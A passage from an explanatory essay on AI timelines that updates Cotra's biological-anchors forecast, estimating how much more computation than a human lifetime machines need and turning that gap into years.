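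The unit here is Cotra's lifetime of 1e24 FLOP, the computation a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in 32 years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training computation of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP.

Developers publish little about newer models, so the figure for 2026 is an outsider's estimate. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) estimates that pretraining the year's largest models takes about 1.3e27 FLOP, and he thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. Their total training compute is higher because the estimate covers only pretraining.

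| Model | Year of training | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2e25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 |
| Largest model of 2026 (Nesov's estimate) | 2026 | 1.3e27 | 1,300 |

1,300 lifetimes is +3.1 orders of magnitude. The data gap is much wider. Nesov's largest model uses about 1.3 trillion parameters on each token, so by the rule of 6 it trained on about 170 trillion tokens. That is more than 800,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood.

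### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation it would need with *effective compute*, which is the number of FLOP a developer can afford multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If new algorithms halve the FLOP needed for a given performance, the same number of FLOP provides twice as much effective compute.

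Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review in which John Crox checked the expected growth rates against Epoch AI's data. Crox was reviewing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds AI that speeds up its own development, but most of the criticisms apply to both models. Effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6. Algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 1.3, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Physical compute accounts for the rest, having grown by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 2.8.

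The totals are less certain than they look. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which appears to be Crox's own text, puts growth at about 12-fold a year, against an expected 2.5-fold. Using Epoch AI's current rate of 5-fold a year for physical compute would raise the 12 to 15. In every version, growth was much faster than the forecasters expected.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the best network of 2019 could match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, with 44 times fewer training FLOP. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological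 anchors inputs*, gives Cotra's halving time as 2 to 3.5 years, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. Alexander thinks the benchmark was misleading because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few savings left to find, while there was plenty of room for improvement at the frontier.

Her spending forecast was much closer. She expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025, and *Takeoff speeds update* cites an estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which came out early that year. Hadshar reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected only $35 million by the end of 2024. Their inputs would have moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

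### Why the multiplier changes over time

The efficiency multiplier divides the FLOP needed to train a set of abilities by the brain's computation, which is the same every year. The multiplier falls whenever someone finds a way to train the same abilities with fewer FLOP, so any estimate of it needs a date. Cotra's +3 assumes the methods of 2020.

Six years of progress at 3 times a year comes to

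3^6 = 729, or 2.9 orders of magnitude.

Taking this off would lower Cotra's +3 to +0.1, and a machine trained with today's methods would need only about 1.4 human lifetimes of computation. (A multiplier estimated from models of 2026 already includes this progress, so subtracting it again would be double counting.)

The subtraction is right only if gains on the things researchers measured carry over to general ability.

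### What "three times a year" measures

The figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. They caution that the study covers only pretraining and that the estimated rate varied widely across the dozens of ways they modelled the data. Text prediction is also an awkward measure for this purpose, because models are already better at it than people.

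Tests of knowledge and reasoning give rates at least as high. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calculates that this comparison implies a gain of about 2 to 5 times a year. His best guess for training as a whole is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. He also acknowledges that his 2024 study assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any one time, and that correcting this could make progress as much as nine times slower.

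The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level with the least compute, and finds that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Such models can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, but BERT had to be trained first. The first machine to reach human-level ability will have no better machine to learn from, so these rates probably overstate how quickly the compute it needs is falling.

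### Gains that came from scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured progress to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. The benefits of both grow with the size of the training run. In their small experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs: a factor of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from the better balance and about 2.6 from everything else.

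The 2020 methods that Cotra assumed for her +3 already included transformers, which date from 2017 and were used for GPT-3. The factor of 352 is therefore not progress since her forecast, even though part of it appeared only when companies trained larger models. Excluding it leaves a gain of about a factor of 10, some of which also came before 2020. On this account, better algorithms reduce the +3 by less than one order of magnitude, at least up to 2023.

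The evidence for such a small gain has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute and left out most of the gains from better data and post-training. Larger training runs also can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller final run to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model.

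### Better data counted as better algorithms

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) draws partly on the same research and reaches a similar figure. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. A factor of 10 over that period is about 1.3 times a year, the rate Alexander says the forecasters expected. If Byrnes is right, Cotra's guess was reasonable for learning algorithms, and the progress she missed came mostly from better data.

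Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better training text. Only the algorithms and the text reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 per year. The breakdown is a guess, but it shows that the cost of training can fall this much without a dramatic improvement in learning.

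Savings from better data should count in full when the multiplier is used to estimate the size of a future training run. They should mostly be left out when judging whether machines have become better learners, because human experts and larger models did part of the work of improving the data, and the FLOP count omits that work. Companies also choose data to improve the skills that customers pay for and benchmarks test, so the savings may be much smaller for other abilities.

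Some algorithmic gains lower the efficiency multiplier but widen the data gap. By Nesov's reading of the research, a model that uses only an eighth of its parameters on each token needs about a third as much training compute as a dense one, but works best with three times as many tokens per active parameter.

### Running the test

Cotra's medians for the lifetime anchor, 1e27 FLOP and then 1e28 after her final adjustment, both assume the methods of 2020. At 3 times a year, the largest run of 2026 is equivalent to

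1.3e27 × 729 ≈ 1e30 FLOP with 2020 methods,

which is 100 to 1,000 times her median. The table gives the results for other rates of progress.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over six years | Cotra's +3, updated to 2026 | Largest 2026 run, in 2020 FLOP | The same run compared with one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5 | +2.3 | 6e27 | +3.8 |
| 2 times | 64 | +1.2 | 8e28 | +4.9 |
| 3 times | 729 | +0.1 | 1e30 | +6.0 |
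| 10 times | 1 million | −3.0 | 1e33 | +9.1 |

Every row exceeds the median of 1e27, and all but the first exceed 1e28. If the median was about right, transformative AI should probably exist by now.

AI has become much more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Alexander reported in 2026 that models had progressed from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a full day.

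AI also helps with AI research, though nobody has a firm figure for how much. *Takeoff speeds update* guesses that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks. Later models seem to help more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

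Economic growth has not risen from about 3% a year to the 20% to 30% that Cotra's definition requires, a rate that would double the world economy within four years.

AI of late 2026 is probably not yet transformative in Cotra's sense. Slow growth doesn't quite settle the matter, because her definition depends on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. Businesses take years to adopt new tools, so the models could qualify before growth speeds up. But growth of 20% a year would require AI to run long projects with little help and to do or direct a great deal of physical work, and success on tasks of up to about a day is weak evidence that it can do either.

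### What the result implies

If 1,300 lifetimes of computation have not been enough with current methods, the adjustment for those methods is above +3.1. This lower bound doesn't depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, because it comes from comparing an actual 2026 training run directly with a brain.

The limit also rules out an adjustment of +0.1, the result of subtracting 2.9 from Cotra's +3. That adjustment would mean that about 1.4e24 FLOP is enough today, and companies have trained models with nearly a thousand times as much. Either +3 was too low for the methods of 2020, or the measured gains don't fully carry over to general ability. The record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but choosing a value for 2026 doesn't require knowing which.

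The true value is above +3.1, but how far above is still unknown. Nesov projects a run of about 2e28 FLOP in 2028. If that run produced transformative AI, the adjustment for 2028 methods would be at most +4.3. That result would also fit Cotra's hypotheses based on brain-sized networks, the lowest of which has a median of 1e31 FLOP with 2020 methods. At 3 times a year, effective compute is already within a factor of about ten of that median. Early success would therefore not show that the lifetime anchor was the right one.

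The lower limit is less certain than the calculation implies, because a failed run shows that its FLOP were too few only if the developer used them well. Today's models use a lot of computation to learn more facts and languages than any one person knows, and they get little practice at handling objects or at staying in one job for a year. The same FLOP might produce a more capable model if the training data were different. The limit also depends on the estimate of the brain's speed, and falls from +5.1 if the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s to +1.1 at 1e17.

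### Human level arrives at different times for different abilities

Machines reach human level one ability at a time, so the multiplier should be tested separately for each ability. When a model first matches people at an ability, its training compute sets an upper limit on the multiplier for that ability. If no model has matched people yet, the compute used in the largest training run so far suggests a lower limit.

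*Takeoff speeds update* reports METR's July 2024 finding that, on tests of software and research skills, GPT-4o could do about as much as a fairly good researcher does in 30 minutes. Nesov's figures imply that GPT-4o took roughly 2e26 FLOP to train, so the adjustment for that level of skill is at most +2.3. For tasks of several hours, it is at most about +3.1, based on his estimate of the compute used in the largest training run of 2026. For running a household or managing a company for a year, it is probably higher.

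The leading models have different strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both models know more subjects than any person and are better at mathematics than nearly everyone. But a model can need far more practice than a person to learn a lasting new skill, and perhaps 200 times the computation, as in the earlier example of learning a programming language.

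Cotra's target depends on the slower abilities as much as the economy does. If AI can speed up growth tenfold through software and research alone, an adjustment close to +3 may be enough. But if AI first has to learn unfamiliar jobs from a few weeks of experience, as new employees do, the models trained since 2020 give only a lower limit on the adjustment.

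## Combining the arguments into one range and a forecast

The models trained so far set a floor under the multiplier, but a forecast also needs a middle value and a range. A forecaster can get both from the separate causes by working in this order:

1. Choose a figure for the brain, such as 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, which makes 1e24 FLOP.
2. Choose the ability the machine has to match, and the year whose training methods it uses.
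3. Write down each cause as an adjustment in orders of magnitude, with a sign, a middle value and a range.
4. Merge the causes that rest on the same evidence.
5. Add the middle values and combine the ranges.
6. Compare the result with the models that already exist.
7. Convert the remaining distance into years.

The second step is easy to skip, but it can change the answer more than most of the causes do. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated from the progress of AlphaZero-style programs at Go that going from a skilled human's level to well beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute, or 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. For AI in general, the commenter expects that once machines match the top people, ten times the compute will add only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. If the same rate held at lower levels, matching a one-in-a-thousand expert would take 2.5 orders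 of magnitude more compute than matching the average worker.

### Counting the data gap once

The most common mistake is to count both the data gap and the factors that explain it. Suppose a forecaster enters +5.2 because the illustrative language model trains on 150,000 times as many words as a person encounters. The forecaster then adds +0.5 because babies have innate priors, +0.7 because a network the size of the brain needs about a fifth of the data, and +0.9 because brains replay each experience several times, for a total of +7.3. But the +5.2 already includes the effects of priors, size and replay, since they are all reasons why a person needs so few words.

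It is easy to make this mistake with Cotra's reasons for choosing +3, because she lists the data that models need separately from the priors that babies are born with. She didn't give each item a number and add them up, but anyone who does will count the priors twice.

One sound way to combine the arguments is to start from a gap measured on a real training run and add only what the measurement did not cover, such as abilities the model still lacks. The other is to start from zero, add up the causes, and use the measured gap only as a check.

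The same forecaster made a second mistake by entering a ratio of words where a ratio of computation belongs. The model performs about 1/470 as much computation per word as a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, which is −2.7 orders of magnitude:

+5.2 − 2.7 = +2.5.

So the total of +7.3 is 4.8 orders of magnitude above the measured computation gap.

The mistake even gives the entry for size the wrong sign. A very large network needs less data but more computation, so the entry should be about −0.5, not +0.7.

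### A worked example

This example considers a machine that can learn and do most adult jobs, and assumes that a brain performs 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime. The values below are illustrative and stay close to what the evidence supports, but other choices would also be reasonable.

| Cause | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the brain's hardware | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Learning rule | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
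| Evolution's head start, with any better procedure | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Size | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Replay | −0.2 | 0 | +1 |
| **Sum for the methods of 2026** | −5.7 | 0 | +5.5 |
| Algorithmic progress from 2026 to 2028 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| **Sum for the methods of 2028** | −7.7 | −1 | +5.3 |

The hardware row includes noisy synapses and duplicated feature detectors, which favour the machine, and sparse firing, which favours the brain. Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so the range extends equally far in each direction.

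The third row merges two causes, innate priors and an undiscovered learning procedure. Each has a middle value of +0.5 and a top value of +2, but the merged row has a top value of +3 instead of +4 because the two causes rest partly on the same evidence. The progress row covers two years, assuming better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10, 3 or 1.3 a year.

### Combining the ranges

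The range from −5.7 to +5.5 is too wide, because it requires all five causes to sit at the same extreme at once. If the causes are independent, their spreads combine as the root of the sum of the squares. The low values lie 1, 1.5, 1, 2 and 0.2 below the middle values, and the high values lie 1, 1, 2, 0.5 and 1 above them:

spread below = √(1² + 1.5² + 1² + 2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.9

spread above = √(1² + 1² + 2² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 2.7.

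The range for the methods of 2026 is then −2.9 to +2.7. Treating the two sides separately is a shortcut, but it does little harm here because some of the lopsided ranges extend further down and others further up. Size accounts for about half of the squared spread below the middle, and evolution's head start accounts for more than half of it above, so better evidence on replay would hardly narrow the range.

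The causes are probably not independent, though. If size explains more of the data gap than the table allows, the brain is saving data by spending computation, and the entry for size should be lower. That also leaves less of the gap for priors or a better procedure to explain, so their entry should be lower too. For two causes with spreads a and b and a correlation of r,

combined spread = √(a² + b² + 2rab).

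On the low side, the spreads for size (2) and evolution's head start (1) combine to 2.2 if the two are independent and to 3 if they always move together. The full range widens to between −4.5 and +4.3 if every pair of causes in the table has a correlation of 0.5.

The figure for the brain's computation is also uncertain, by about two orders of magnitude either way. This error cancels for a forecaster who starts from a real training run, because they divide by the brain figure to get the multiplier and then multiply by it to get the training FLOP. A forecaster who adds up causes only multiplies by the figure, so the error remains. In the example, it raises the spread for independent causes from about 2.8 orders of magnitude to √(2.8² + 2²), or 3.4, and the training run would then need between 4e20 and 2.5e27 FLOP.

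### Checking the sum against the record

Most of that range is ruled out for the ability to learn and do most adult jobs. The largest training run of 2026 used about 1.3e27 FLOP, or +3.1, and did not produce a machine with that ability. I treat this result as a cut-off, as Cotra did when adjusting for products that companies had failed to build, and leave it out of the table because the table lists causes.

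Suppose the range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the probabilities follow a bell curve. If the causes are independent, only about 12% of the curve lies above 1.3e27 FLOP. That remaining part has a median of +4.1, and a tenth of it lies above +6. If the causes have a correlation of 0.5, about 20% of the curve lies above 1.3e27 FLOP. That part has a median of +4.8, and a tenth of it lies above +7.7. The example therefore gives a middle value between +4 and +5, with a long upper tail.

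If a check rules out four fifths or more of an estimate's probability, some of the estimate's inputs are probably wrong. The allowance for priors and a better procedure may be too small for a machine that has to learn unfamiliar jobs. Or that allowance may be about right and the floor too strict, because a training run of the same size might succeed with different data. Both are plausible, so it would be sensible to keep perhaps a tenth of the probability below +3.1.

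The same table fits other abilities much better. For software tasks that take a person several hours, existing models imply a multiplier of at most about +3.1, which is consistent with a range of −2.9 to +2.7.

### Published views on one scale

Forecasters state their views in different units, which makes it hard to see how much they disagree. This section puts the forecasts on one scale, orders of magnitude above or below 1e24 FLOP.

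Byrnes expects a mature version of the brain's algorithm to train on about one gaming GPU. Running at 8e13 FLOP/s for a lifetime of 1e9 seconds takes 8e22 FLOP, an adjustment of −1.1. (He expects researchers to actually use something like ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks, which would lower the figure further.) His own upper bound for the brain is 1e14 FLOP/s, or 1e23 FLOP over a lifetime. Relative to that, 8e22 FLOP is an adjustment of −0.1, close to parity with the brain.

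The defender of current methods who answered Byrnes thinks training will take at least 1,000 times the compute the best consumer GPU provides. Over the same period, that minimum is 8e25 FLOP, or +1.9.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that 30 years of human learning takes 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP, and argues that networks trained with that amount of compute already have much, though not all, of human ability. This puts his estimate near 0. The reader who commented on Go programs expects the first working versions of a new algorithm to be about 1,000 times less compute-efficient than a person, which is +3.

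| View | Training computation | Adjustment, brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Adjustment, brain at 1e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, mature new algorithm | 8e22 FLOP | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Cannell, existing networks | 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP | −1 to +1 | 0 to +2 |
| Defender of current methods | at least 8e25 FLOP | at least +1.9 | at least +2.9 |
| Reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, first versions of a new algorithm | 1,000 lifetimes | +3 | +3 |
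| Cotra, methods of 2020 | 1,000 lifetimes | +3 | +3 |

The last two rows don't change with the brain estimate because both views are stated as ratios. A lower estimate only reduces the FLOP they imply. If a view is stated in GPUs or FLOP, a lower estimate raises the multiplier instead.

The views also concern different algorithms, so averaging them would make little sense. Byrnes and the reader could agree about where a new algorithm ends up. The reader thinks most of the work will be getting from about +3 down to 0, while Byrnes expects that stretch to be short.

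### From orders of magnitude to years

The distance left to cover is the required computation divided by the largest training run so far. In years,

years = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ log10(growth per year).

After 2020, effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year. At that rate, growing by an order of magnitude takes about 1 year. At the 3.6-fold yearly rate that forecasters had expected, it would take 1.8 years.

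Effective compute already includes better algorithms, so it should be paired with the sum for 2026 methods. The sum for 2028 should be paired with a forecast of physical compute, such as Nesov's forecast of a 2e28 FLOP run in 2028. Pairing the 2028 sum with effective compute would count two years of algorithmic progress twice.

The growth rate can matter more than the multiplier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Davidson's version of the forecast had a median date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when Crox put in the measured growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the original forecast as overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values. The original forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

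Growth will probably slow eventually, since companies can't keep multiplying their spending. One projection has physical compute growing only about 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2045. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year over that period, effective compute doubles each year and grows tenfold every 3.3 years. The table counts years from the end of 2026.

| Adjustment, methods of 2026 | Growth of 10.7 times a year | Growth of 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year for two years, then 2 times |
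|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| +5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| +6 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| +8 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 11.4 |

With a middle value of +4 to +5, the decisive training run would take place between late 2027 and spring 2030, and its economic effects would come later. This is a worked example, not a prediction to rely on, because the middle value depends heavily on where the cut-off falls.

The multiplier matters more when growth is slow. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the difference between +4 and +8 orders of magnitude is about four years, so an error of one order of magnitude shifts the forecast by about a year. If growth drops after two years, the difference between +4 and +8 is more than ten years. Slower growth delays the late end of the forecast but hardly changes the early end, because companies reach the low values before the slowdown.

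The compute a small research group can afford already grows slowly. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3e23 FLOP, which they take to be roughly one human lifetime of computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 five years later. At that rate, a group with a fixed budget has to wait about six years for ten times as much compute. If a new algorithm has to come from such a group, as Byrnes thinks it might, it matters a great deal whether the first version needs one lifetime of computation or 1,000.

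### Questions to ask about someone else's multiplier

- *How much computation does the estimate assign to the brain, and over how many years?* Without both numbers, nobody can turn the multiplier into FLOP.
- *Is the figure about training or running?* In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, the 75% odds on a gaming PC are for running a finished AI. So is the 3e17 FLOP/s that was the median answer on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2023.
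- *Is any entry a ratio of words, examples, hours of practice or joules?* Each of these needs converting into operations first.
- *If one entry turned out to be the whole explanation, would another have to shrink?* Then the two overlap and belong in one row.
- *Which ability does the machine have to match, and has a model already matched it?* If so, that model's training FLOP sets a ceiling.
- *Which year's methods does the multiplier assume?* If the forecast also uses effective compute, both should start from the same year.
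- *How wide is the final range?* Unless some causes offset one another, it can't be narrower than the widest single entry. If it equals the sum of all the extremes, the forecaster has assumed that every cause errs in the same direction.
- *How much of the range have existing training runs already ruled out?* If the answer is most of it, look for a missing cause before trusting what is left.
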